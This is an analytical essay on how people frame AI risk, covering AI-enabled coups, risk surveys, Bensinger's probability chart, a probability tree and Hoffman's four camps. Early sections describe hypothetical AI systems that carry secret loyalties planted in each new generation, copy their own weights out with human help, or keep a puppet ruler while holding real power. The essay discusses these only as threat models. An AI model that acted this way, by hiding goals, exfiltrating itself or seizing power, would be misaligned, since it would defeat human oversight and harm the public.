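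Ngo thought that where a system runs matters a great deal to governments. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas, one deployed by a company to a million people and one used throughout a major military are very different problems. He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, so that people wouldn't always have to ask which of them is in charge. Such coalitions range from terrorist cells to large institutions. People who worry about small ones fear that AI will spread too widely, while people who worry about large ones fear that too few will control it. Ngo suspected that America's two parties would each adopt one of these worries, and he hoped AI safety wouldn't split along the same line.

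Ngo's argument works best for a system that is already acting, since whoever has to stop it may not have time to find out who gave the order. It works less well for prevention. Vetting users does nothing about a goal that a system acquired in training, and making a system more obedient weakens coalitions led by AIs while strengthening those led by people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this tradeoff, and nobody can weigh it without asking who is in charge. Ngo said only that people can usually ignore that question, so he could accept this exception. He also needs to define "illegitimate", which will be hard to agree on when the coalition includes an elected government.

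### Obedient machines and human helpers

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could remove this check. A leader might replace these people with AI systems that openly obey only him, build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or keep the most capable AI to himself. In their hypothetical example, the head of a US national project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. That AI builds a secret loyalty to him into each new generation of systems, including the army's, until he can order combat robots to surround the White House.

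A coup like this is hard to place in Google DeepMind's four areas. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that goes against the developer's intent, but here the man in charge of development intends the harm. The coup doesn't result from a mistake by the system, and it isn't a structural risk if one man's change of mind would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas don't cover everything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition of misuse doesn't mention developers, so it clearly covers the coup.

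Secret loyalties are even harder to classify as misuse or misalignment. If an army's robots are secretly loyal to a plotter, they are misaligned with the army's intentions but aligned with the plotter's, so calling them "misaligned" is unclear without saying whose intentions count. The remedy is clearer, because an audit for hidden aims could find such aims whether a person planted them or they arose in training.

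People can also end up serving a misaligned AI. Shah and colleagues imagine one that gets a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, and they would apply safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. In the discussion below *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that introduced the report, one participant imagined AIs that keep a human ruler in place because he is convenient for international politics. The ruler believes he is in charge, but the AIs are certain to win eventually. The participants couldn't settle whether that would be a human takeover or an AI takeover.

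The classification matters to anyone who thinks one outcome is much worse than the other. Another reader supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. A human takeover that reliably prevented an AI takeover would then be an improvement whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%. Someone replied that the risk of an AI takeover would indeed be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race within that country, but that human takeovers would disproportionately replace futures in which nobody took over. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily get other people to monitor it because most of them oppose him, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. If the AI hands him power instead, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.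 The 10% figure is also doubtful, since the post's author has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

### What safety leaders and security officials fear

In February 2026 the organizers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is well above the median.

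The question combined two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The question also didn't ask about causes, so the estimates can't show how much of the 25% reflects fear of misaligned AI and how much reflects fear of people misusing it.

A question about resources came closer. Respondents said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and the mean score was +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, a slight preference for less work. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents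 who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

One explanation is that people who expect more time also expect researchers to use it to solve alignment, whereas more time wouldn't obviously restrain a would-be dictator. But the scores don't necessarily measure how much respondents fear each problem. One respondent considered all the problems extremely important and gave the highest ratings to the most neglected. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top, and technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen, with 15% choosing it.

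The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% of respondents put it no later than 2035. Respondents with earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

A critic objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, recommended memos in which prominent members of the group urged more attention to human takeover, and then polled the attendees. The critic guessed that this outlook represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organizer replied that attendees had voted many of those memos up, and that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them. The objection still weakens the result on human takeover, because attendees would probably have scored misalignment higher if more of them had come from MIRI,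 for example.

The security practitioners had different worries. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), who surveyed them, found that 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to US national security. Disinformation followed with 51%, and 39% chose people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. The question was about national security, which naturally brings enemies to mind. The sample may also overrepresent people interested in AI risk, because the researchers recruited through professional networks. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, supported the work.

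Yet the same practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI would escape human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. Many of them apparently think people could lose control of AI without mass deaths, whereas Barnett and Scher think that loss of control would probably end in extinction. Whether someone expects loss of control to cause mass deaths may matter more than whether they call the danger misuse or misalignment.

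The two groups also see each other's work differently. One summit respondent expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and therefore wanted the safety community to spend less on it. The same respondent thought the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

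## Timelines and risk estimates

Vera and Noor gave the same risk estimate for different reasons, which a single number could not show. One remedy is to ask people for more numbers. Rob Bensinger, who drew Scott Alexander's favorite AI political compass, made a one-page chart of probabilities in 2023. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, published a probability tree. Neither tool sorts users into camps, and both let users give their views on when advanced AI will arrive separately from their views on how dangerous it will be.

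### Bensinger's snapshots

By December 2023, Bensinger thought arguments about AI on Twitter had become tribal, with people asking whether someone was a doomer, an accelerationist, an effective altruist or a techno-optimist. In *AI Views Snapshots*, Bensinger (2023) called for concrete claims and probabilities, with "fewer vague slogans and vague expressions of certainty". He posted an image of twelve statements and encouraged people to fill in and share their own copies. Many of the statements are about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

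| Subject | Statements |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Building STEM+ AI is physically impossible; it will exist by 2035; it will exist by 2100 |
| Danger, if someone builds it | Within ten years AIs will be able to disempower humanity; within ten years they will do it; the first STEM+ AI will do it within three months |
| Remedies | In principle, humanity could build vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good; researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem to prevent world-endangering AI; governments will generally be reasonable about AI risk; technical research prevents catastrophe better than policy work |
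| Values | If AI wiped out humanity and colonized the universe, the future would go about as well as with us, or better; never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy |

For each statement, users mark their own probability, from under 1% to over 99%, and the probabilities a reasonable and informed person could hold. One reader put the chance that AIs would disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI at under 1%, thought 10% was wrong but within reason, and couldn't see how a reasonable person would go higher. Knowing this range helps more in predicting how an argument with this reader would go than knowing only their own estimate. But the range depends on who counts as informed, and another reader guessed that fewer than 1,000 people on earth did.

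The statements about danger are conditional on someone building STEM+ AI, so the answers don't depend on when it arrives. Suppose Vera gives a 95% chance of STEM+ AI by 2035 and Tomas gives 10%, but both see a 10% chance that AIs would disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival. They would give the same answer to the statement about danger, but the chance that STEM+ AI arrives by 2035 and then leads to disempowerment within ten years is 9.5% for Vera and 1% for Tomas. If someone asked them only about the next twenty years, Tomas would sound much less worried than Vera, even though they consider the technology equally dangerous.

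### What readers' answers revealed

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in the chart and gave a 99% chance that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. A reader asked whether this was a contradiction. It would be if "by 2100" meant at any time before then, but Tang was thinking of 2100 itself. Tang expected human scientists to have improved so much by then, with the help of new ways of cooperating, that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. The reader found this wild and thought people would only slow the AIs down, but said it might happen if the law allowed advanced AI only in combination with people.

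The 1% estimate comes from optimism about people, though it looks like doubt about AI. Bensinger defined STEM+ AI by comparison with human scientists, so the standard rises if they improve. A fixed standard, such as a list of particular discoveries, would have avoided this problem.

In the same exchange, the chart worked as Bensinger intended. The reader saw from Tang's answers that they disagreed most about whether researchers would solve alignment in time and whether governments would be reasonable. Tang had seen policymakers, laboratories and journalists begin to take the risks seriously, and knew from work on pandemics that governments can move fast once a specific harm has occurred. The reader agreed that concern was growing but expected advanced AI to arrive before it had grown enough. Tang also expected advanced AI soon, but thought it was improving slowly enough (a "slow takeoff")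 for good-enough alignment to keep pace.

Other statements combined questions that should have been separate. The one about three months covers both how fast AI becomes powerful and whether it is misaligned. A user who thinks a sudden jump in power is 80% likely, with a 5% chance that the resulting AI is misaligned, should answer 4%. So should a user who gives the jump 5% and misalignment 80%, even though the first user expects a very fast upheaval that goes well and the second a slow one that goes badly. A reader suggested asking only about speed, or about speed assuming the AI is misaligned.

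The same reader asked whether AI "disempowers" humanity if a benevolent system takes over and creates a pleasant world. Another reader used a private definition, under which humanity stays in power as long as most governments collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half the world's energy goes to ends that particular people want. Two users with different definitions could post different estimates without disagreeing about what will happen.

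One reader raised a subtler problem with the statement about AI replacing humanity. The reader imagined that an AI-only future had a 1% chance of being great and a 99% chance of being mediocre, while a human future had a 40% chance of being great. The AI-only future would then be at least as good as the human one about 60% of the time, mostly because both would be mediocre. A user could honestly answer 60% and still think replacing humanity would eliminate nearly all the chance of a great future.

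Bensinger put the probability that technical research is less useful than policy work at about 90%. A reader was worried to hear this from someone at an organization that does technical research, and asked whether he thought too little time was left or doubted that the research would succeed at all. The second reason would apply even if AI were fifty years away. The reader who gave under 1% to disempowerment also rated technical research low, but because they mainly feared that companies would control their AI perfectly well and use it to make most people economically worthless.

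Readers soon built a web version and a spreadsheet for comparing recorded answers. Bensinger had said he was leaving out many important questions and wanted only to start conversations. The twelve answers don't combine into a total, so users can see where they differ but not how much each difference affects their overall risk estimate.

### A probability tree

Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, published in May 2026, tried to calculate this. They wanted a structure that people could share whatever they believed, so they built it entirely from mathematical statements. At every fork the site applies the same rule:

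P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

E is the event a user worries about, such as an existential catastrophe in the next 30 years. A is a set of possible worlds, such as those in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely. P(E|A) is the probability of E if we live in one of those worlds. The rule multiplies the probability of E in each kind of world by the probability of that kind of world, then adds the results.

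Lena, an invented user, thinks there is an 80% chance that AI raises the risk of existential catastrophe. If it does, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. If it doesn't, she puts the chance at 2%, from causes such as nuclear war. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.124, or 12.4%.

The full tree splits the first of these cases three more times:

| Fork | One side | Other side |
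|---|---|---|
| Does AI make the danger worse? | Yes, for example by helping someone make a lethal pathogen | No; it has no effect or reduces the danger |
| If so, is one AI mainly responsible? | One dominant system | Several; no system matters more than all the others together |
| If one, does it have an internal model of the catastrophe? | It can work out that an action might cause one | It can't, like a simple missile-warning system with authority to retaliate |
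| If it has a model, does it expect the catastrophe? | It expects the danger and goes ahead | It misjudges the effects of its own action |

A user enters a probability for each of the four forks and for the danger at each of the five endings, or can enter a number higher up the map to avoid the detail. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, the second post in the series, requires the two sides of a fork to be mutually exclusive, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Its cases with several AIs include systems that fight each other, weak systems that conspire against people, and governments frightened by each other's AI.

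The fourth fork exists because the team noticed, while building the tree, that they had been assuming AI would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted one. They came to think a catastrophic mistake by a powerful, otherwise aligned system was significantly more likely than they had supposed. They compared anyone who doubts this to a chimpanzee reasoning that humans are clever enough to reach the moon, so they could never be foolish enough to change the climate.

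The forks don't separate misuse from misalignment. An AI that obeys a terrorist and one that pursues its own aims may both expect the deaths they cause, and the second post classifies an AI that arms a rogue nation under the single dominant system. Vera and Noor could therefore enter the same nine numbers and still vote differently on the plan for a national project.

### Sensitivity and cruxes

The site calculates how much the total would change if a user changed each input. For Lena's three numbers, the effects of a ten-point increase are:

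| Input | Lena's value | Effect on her total |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the danger worse | 80% | +1.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it does | 15% | +8 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 2% | +2 points |

The first figure is small because the danger in the two kinds of world differs by only 13 points, 2% versus 15%. Even if Lena became certain that AI makes things worse, her total would rise only to 15%. She would do better to think hard about the second number. However, the table treats every ten-point change as equally plausible, and raising the danger without AI from 2% to 12% would need extraordinary evidence.

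A crux is a question whose answer would move one person towards another's conclusion. The site looks for cruxes by swapping one input at a time between two users. Omar agrees with Lena except on the chance of catastrophe if AI makes the danger worse, which he puts at 40%. His total is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 32.4%. The gap between their totals is 20 points, and it would disappear if either persuaded the other on that question.

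If Omar is also less sure that AI makes the danger worse, and gives it only 50%, his total falls to 21%. He and Lena then seem closer, although they now disagree about two things. If Lena accepts his 50%, her total drops from 12.4% to 8.5%, further from his. If she accepts his 40%, her total rises to 32.4%, well above his. Herrington and colleagues point out in a footnote that two people can agree on more of the facts and end up with totals that are further apart.

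In their example, if one user raised their estimate of the danger from several AIs from 10% to 15%, their total risk estimate would rise by 2.2 points. This implies that the user sees about a 44% chance that we live in a world where the danger comes from several AIs. The other user's total would move by 2.4 points, which implies 48%. So the two users nearly agree about what kind of world we live in but disagree about how dangerous it is.

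Users can also enter ranges. If Lena thinks the first probability could be anywhere from 60% to 90% and the second anywhere from 5% to 30%, the most extreme combinations give totals of 3.8% and 27.2%. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend a second method, which draws each number at random many times and reports the spread of the results. The resulting range is narrower because extreme values seldom coincide in independent draws. But someone who is too optimistic about one kind of AI danger is probably too optimistic about others, so this range may be too narrow.

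### Objections to the tree

Readers mostly objected to the choice of forks. One thought that whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe was basically irrelevant, and suspected the team had added the question in response to LeCun. This reader would have preferred questions about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and how likely governments are to take extinction seriously. Another also found the last two forks irrelevant, and thought the probability depended mostly on how hard alignment is and on whether countries would agree to a treaty strong enough to ban dangerous AI, which would give researchers more time.

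The team replied that they added the fork about internal models after realizing that "AI" includes old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. They thought a dangerous machine that has no idea what it is doing was a very different problem from one that knows. They accepted that any shared structure will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. They also pointed out that users can change the period the tree covers.

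That last reply is only partly satisfying, because the reader asked how quickly AI would improve, and the period limits when the catastrophe happens. Tomas expects AI to outdo experts in 40 years, so his total would be low on a 30-year tree and higher on a 100-year one. Nothing in the tree would show that his expected date was the reason. Similarly, a user can allow for a treaty by lowering the danger at each ending, but the crux analysis can then show only that two people disagree about the danger, not that treaties are the reason.

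A member of the project made a more basic objection in *Are we locked into P(doom)*. An earlier version of the tree began with "Dangerous AI occurs" and had a dozen questions on what the AI could do but only two on the world around it. Its makers hadn't agreed on what counts as a goal, or whether indifference counts as misalignment, and the member argued that a probability means little until people have settled such definitions. The member then built another tool, which starts from the conditions that make the world vulnerable. It multiplies the probabilities that those conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they get worse faster than people can fix them.

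The replies to Bensinger show that the complaint about definitions is fair, but the alternative has problems with its own definitions. The dissenter removed the threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, because any threshold would be debatable. Without it, "doom" could include an epidemic that spreads faster than doctors can respond in January and is over by June. The first two conditions also seem close to certain already, so nearly all the disagreement would be about the third.

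The tree comes with profiles of prominent people for users to compare themselves with. An AI system generated the numbers from each person's public statements, and the site's makers say the people themselves haven't endorsed them. A single public risk estimate doesn't determine most of the numbers in the tree. Someone who has said only "about 20%" might be certain that AI makes things worse and put the danger at 20%, or might think it 40% likely that AI makes things worse and put the danger at 47% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. When a user's number differs from a profile's, the profile's number may therefore be the AI system's guess rather than the person's own view.

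### When one changes and the other doesn't

Timelines affect risk estimates because advanced AI can't cause a catastrophe before it exists, and an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI catastrophe, has listed eleven claims, of which a person must accept at least one to reject the argument that AI will destroy us. The first is that AGI isn't coming soon. Others are that AI won't be a physical threat, that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that researchers can solve the alignment of superhuman AI. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore still reject the argument by accepting at least one of the other ten claims.

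Liam Robins, a mathematics student, has used this list to calculate his own estimate. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started with a figure that he later gave as 3.38%. During an episode of Shapira's show, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), his estimate rose from 3% to 8%. He published a sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, in 2026. He was already confident of rapid progress in 2025 and became more so over the following year, and he now thinks AGI will most likely exist by 2040. His risk estimate grew fivefold with no comparable change in his timeline.

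Most of the change didn't come from his beliefs about AI either. Multiplying his probabilities for the eleven claims gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. In 2025 he then reduced the result more than tenfold, partly because many earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed and partly because industry and government insiders, who know the most, weren't warning of disaster. He now rejects both reasons, and the insiders have started to warn. He still adjusts for the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, but gives them a weight of 60% instead of 80%. Their median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his estimate became 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42%. With the same method, his 2025 beliefs would have given about 15.5%, so only about 2 of the 14 points came from changes in what he believed about AI. Some of those changes lowered his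 estimate. For example, he had become more hopeful that people could spot and stop a rogue AI, because governments and companies were reacting to smaller incidents. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. At 80%, his estimate would have been about 9%.

Forecasters have also published new timelines without new estimates of the risk. The best-known case is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence destroys humanity. At the start of 2026, it predicted that AI able to write code on its own would arrive later than its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had rolled back his "timeline for AI doom". But eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that the update, unlike the original scenario, did not try to predict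 whether or when AI might destroy humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. Four newspapers had mistaken the default forecast on its website for Kokotajlo's, although it used the median settings of his colleague Eli Lifland.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

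Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it isn't directly comparable with a date that allows for a pause. Someone who gives a later date might agree with them about the technology but expect governments to step in. Lifland and colleagues also conclude that a pause is urgent, but that conclusion needs a second premise, that companies aren't on track to align the system they forecast. A reader who accepts the date but rejects this premise could treat the 2027 date as a reason to hurry.

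A timeline estimate depends on which event it is for. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*: the arrival of an AI system with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return (after which people can no longer change the outcome), AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. He thinks the chance that AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 is under 50% but not far under, but he considers passing the point of no return that year a realistic possibility but unlikely.

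The last of Mowshowitz's events is itself a risk, so anyone who gives a timeline for it has assumed that it will happen. A timeline for an earlier event leaves open whether the last one will happen and how long people would have between one event and the next. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance of less than a year and a 25% chance of ten years or more. Two people who agreed on when the first kind of AI would arrive could still disagree about whether governments would have months or a decade to respond.

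The superforecasters whom Robins cites show that timelines may explain little of the disagreement about AI risk. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Assuming that AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Yet their median probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than fifty years later, was only 2.4%. Even if they thought such AI only 50% likely to arrive this century, that would imply a risk of just 5% once it exists. The safety leaders surveyed in February put the risk at 25%, though they also counted permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. They expect AGI sooner, but nearly all of the difference in risk estimates must come from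 what the two groups think will happen after it arrives.

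## Reid Hoffman's doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, published *Superagency* with the technology journalist Greg Beato in January 2025. The book names four camps instead of collecting numerical estimates, as Bensinger's chart and the probability tree do. Long had already listed Hoffman among the boosters, and Schneier and Sanders had discussed him with the warriors, but on his own map he is a "bloomer".

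Hoffman has money in several of the companies the debate is about. He gave to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board until early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022, and invests in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. He lists all this in the book's introduction, which Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*. The day before the book came out, he launched Manas AI, which uses AI to look for cancer drugs. By June 2026 he was an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, and both companies had filed to go public.

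### Four beliefs and four policies

The table takes each camp's beliefs, and the policies bloomers want, from a 2025 review of the book, also titled *Superagency*. The doomers' policies come from Shortform, a book summary site, the gloomers' from the Kirkus Reviews piece on *Superagency*, and the zoomers' from a Knowledge at Wharton report on a talk Hoffman gave that week.

| Camp | Belief | Policy |
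|---|---|---|
| Doomers | In the worst case, misaligned superintelligent AI might destroy humanity | Slow or stop development |
| Gloomers | Talk of extinction distracts from nearer risks such as job losses, disinformation and bias | Official oversight |
| Zoomers | The gains from AI will greatly exceed the risks | Full speed ahead |
| Bloomers | AI can speed up human progress, but people must develop and deploy it mindfully | Put AI tools in many hands and regulate cautiously |

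The bloomers' policy depends on what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. A company releases a product early, then changes it in response to how people use it and what they complain about. In the interview *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), Hoffman compared this to cars, which can go faster today because engineers invented better brakes, seat belts and airbags. He wanted lawmakers to similarly turn each concern into something they can measure, and to consider action if the measurement rises alarmingly. He also accepted narrow laws against specific dangers such as terrorism and cybercrime.

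Hoffman argues against pauses and bans because competition between groups makes them hard to coordinate. Holding back a technology is hard for one country and much harder for the whole world, and it gets harder as the technology becomes more powerful. He concluded that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach.

The interviewer asked whether user feedback could catch harms that users don't see. Hoffman answered that people who fear losing control of their lives to AI try ChatGPT and don't experience that. This answer is weak because many of the people AI harms aren't its users. If a bank's software rejects someone's loan application, that person has no product to stop using. Bender and Hanna (2025) made this objection in *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, an episode of their podcast, and added that treating the public as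 users is a poor substitute for democratic decisions. Doomers would raise the objection that Oldenburg and Papyshev faced, that some catastrophes leave no second chance. Early releases do expose faults while systems are still weak, but this helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

### One line or two axes

Ordering the camps from fear to hope as doomer, gloomer, bloomer and zoomer describes their policy views fairly well, since each wants less restraint than the one before it. The order describes their beliefs poorly, because it makes a gloomer a mild sort of doomer. Some writers have used the word that way. Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* described gloomers as people stocking their bunkers in case the doomers are right. Emergent Data's *Zoomer?*, a newsletter guide, dropped "gloomer" and kept the other three names.

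In the book, though, gloomers share the concerns of AI ethics and think the doomers are a distraction. Hanna, director of research at DAIR, said the gloomers were "probably us", meaning Bender and herself. Bender regards the extinction scenario as hype, so if people were placed on the line by their risk estimates, she might well be beyond the zoomers.

The alternative is a quadrant map, with one axis that would run from fear to hope and another from steering AI to letting events run. Bloomers are hopeful and want to steer AI, while zoomers are hopeful and want developers left alone. Doomers fear AI and want the most drastic steering. The fourth quadrant is for people who fear AI but expect it to take its course, and sources differ on whether gloomers belong there. Knowledge at Wharton described gloomers as believing in an inevitable march towards job loss and human displacement, and Bankless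 wrote that they view it "with resignation". Kirkus Reviews, by contrast, described them as favoring official oversight, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought nothing could help.

If gloomers are resigned, each camp gets its own field, but the gloomers' field contains few of the people the word is supposed to describe. Some people are resigned, such as an illustrator who expects image generators to take her work and sees no point in protesting. But DAIR's researchers want communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, so they clearly think the harm is avoidable. If gloomers want strict rules, they share a field with the doomers, and the two camps differ only in which harm they fear, which neither axis measures.

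Bender and Hanna complained that the book misrepresents what people like them would ask for, and that it later merges doomers and gloomers into a single group that wants regulation to stop everything. If so, the book reduces its four camps to two, the hopeful and the fearful. The podcast Keen On America, which interviewed Beato, summarized him as reassuring listeners that doomers and gloomers both "have it all wrong".

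### People with no obvious camp

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, partly fits all four camps. Doomers believe that AI *might* destroy humanity, and "might" covers both a 1% and a 95% chance. Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which makes him a doomer on a fairly loose reading. Like a zoomer, he expects enormous benefits and builds ever stronger systems. Like a bloomer, he releases products to the public and also wants rules. A gloomer could agree with his statements, reported by Wagman (2026), that AI companies themselves are "the next tier of risk" and that their leaders, himself included, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future.

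Like "doomer" and "accelerationist", the names of the camps combine a forecast with a policy. This makes the fictional Paul hard to place, because he has a doomer's forecast and something close to a zoomer's policy. Altman is hard to place for the same reason. Emergent Data gave him as its example of a zoomer, although he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

Hoffman's own main worry is the misuse of AI, which doesn't fit any of his four camps. His doomers fear the AI itself, and his gloomers fear for jobs, truth and fairness. He told a Wharton audience that everyone he worked with in the industry was most concerned about rogue states, terrorists and other bad actors using AI. In July 2026 he wrote in his newsletter that AI helps cyberattackers before it helps defenders, and that the dangerous years in between had already begun.

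Hoffman's four groups also leave out rivalry between countries, although he cares about it a great deal. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, reported that he took the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the United States must stay ahead. At Wharton he compared AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China in which Europe was trying to be the referee, and he advised Europe to play instead because referees never win. Schneier and Sanders gave people who talk like this their own camp. Hoffman's scheme would put an American who wants to race China with the zoomers or the bloomers, depending on how many rules that person would accept.

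### McKinsey's survey of employees

The consulting firm McKinsey sorted workers into the four camps. Its report *Superagency in the Workplace* came out on the same day as the book and drew on 3,613 employees and 238 executives in six countries, according to Melendez (2025), in *McKinsey Report Finds Employees Moving Faster with AI Than Leaders*. McKinsey based its figures for the camps on 3,002 employees in the United States, surveyed in October and November 2024. It defined each camp by one view of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

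| Camp | View of generative AI | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers | It will not align with human values, however it is deployed | 4% |
| Gloomers | It needs close monitoring and control | 37% |
| Bloomers | It needs iterative development with a diverse range of inputs | 39% |
| Zoomers | Developers should be in charge of it, to maximize speed | 20% |

McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI* reports that 16% of doomers and 67% of zoomers had extensive familiarity with generative AI. Doomers made up only 4% of the sample, about 120 people, so sampling error alone could put their true figure anywhere from 9% to 23%. The gap between the camps is still far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that using AI makes people keen on it, since people who are already keen will use it more, and some may overstate how well they know it.

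These camps differ somewhat from Hoffman's. An employee could choose McKinsey's doomer view without fearing extinction, perhaps because they think chatbots will always repeat the prejudices in their training text, while a safety researcher who fears extinction but believes alignment is possible would have to choose another. Vera and Ines, who disagree about extinction but both want restraint, would probably both end up as gloomers. The doomers' view is a prediction, whereas the other three are about how people should develop the technology. Many people surely want both close monitoring and iterative development, so the split between gloomers and bloomers may reflect which phrase appealed to them more. The two-point difference is within the survey's margin of error anyway.

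A manager introducing AI tools could learn from these results that, for instance, more than a third of the staff may want firm checks. But the results are very weak evidence about the wider debate. McKinsey classed 4% of employees as doomers, while two-thirds of the Munk Debate audience saw AI research as an existential threat. That audience had chosen to attend a debate on the subject, but the different questions probably explain more of the gap. The Munk question was about where AI research could lead, and McKinsey's were about a kind of software people already had at work. McKinsey didn't ask employees when AI would match human experts or whether governments should halt its development. A survey of employees also leaves out anyone who is out of work because of AI.

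McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. Melendez's title gives the report's main finding, that employees are moving faster with AI than their leaders. That conclusion is convenient for a firm whose clients are the leaders. The chart of the camps links to a training module on "encouraging experimentation", where reluctance is something for managers to overcome. This doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it helps explain why McKinsey asked workers how they felt about AI and not, for example, whether they thought their employers should be buying it.

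Hoffman and Beato's book also quotes an essay by the writer Ted Chiang. Hoffman's interviewer summarized Chiang's complaint as being that companies approach AI with a "McKinsey mindset" of cutting costs and eliminating jobs. Hoffman said this worried him, but more as a problem of the transition than of the end state. He expected customer service departments to shrink, but thought a company whose salespeople became five times more effective would probably hire more of them.

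### The mapmaker in the sensible place

Hoffman defines doomers by their worst fear, gloomers by what they think is being neglected and zoomers by their enthusiasm. He credits only the bloomers, his own camp, with weighing benefits against risks. Thierer's "realists" are a similar case, and readers of any map with a reasonable-sounding camp should check whether the mapmaker is in it. The book also treats the gloomers' view as a habit of mind, calling their default attitude "problemism", a tendency to see technology as a suspect force. But a researcher who has found that a hiring system marks down women would say she found the problem by examining the system.

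Whether someone is in the middle also depends on how the mapmaker divides the camps. On Long's map, Hoffman is at one end, in the same camp as Andreessen. If Andreessen's kind of optimist gets a separate camp further out, the same opinions make Hoffman a moderate.

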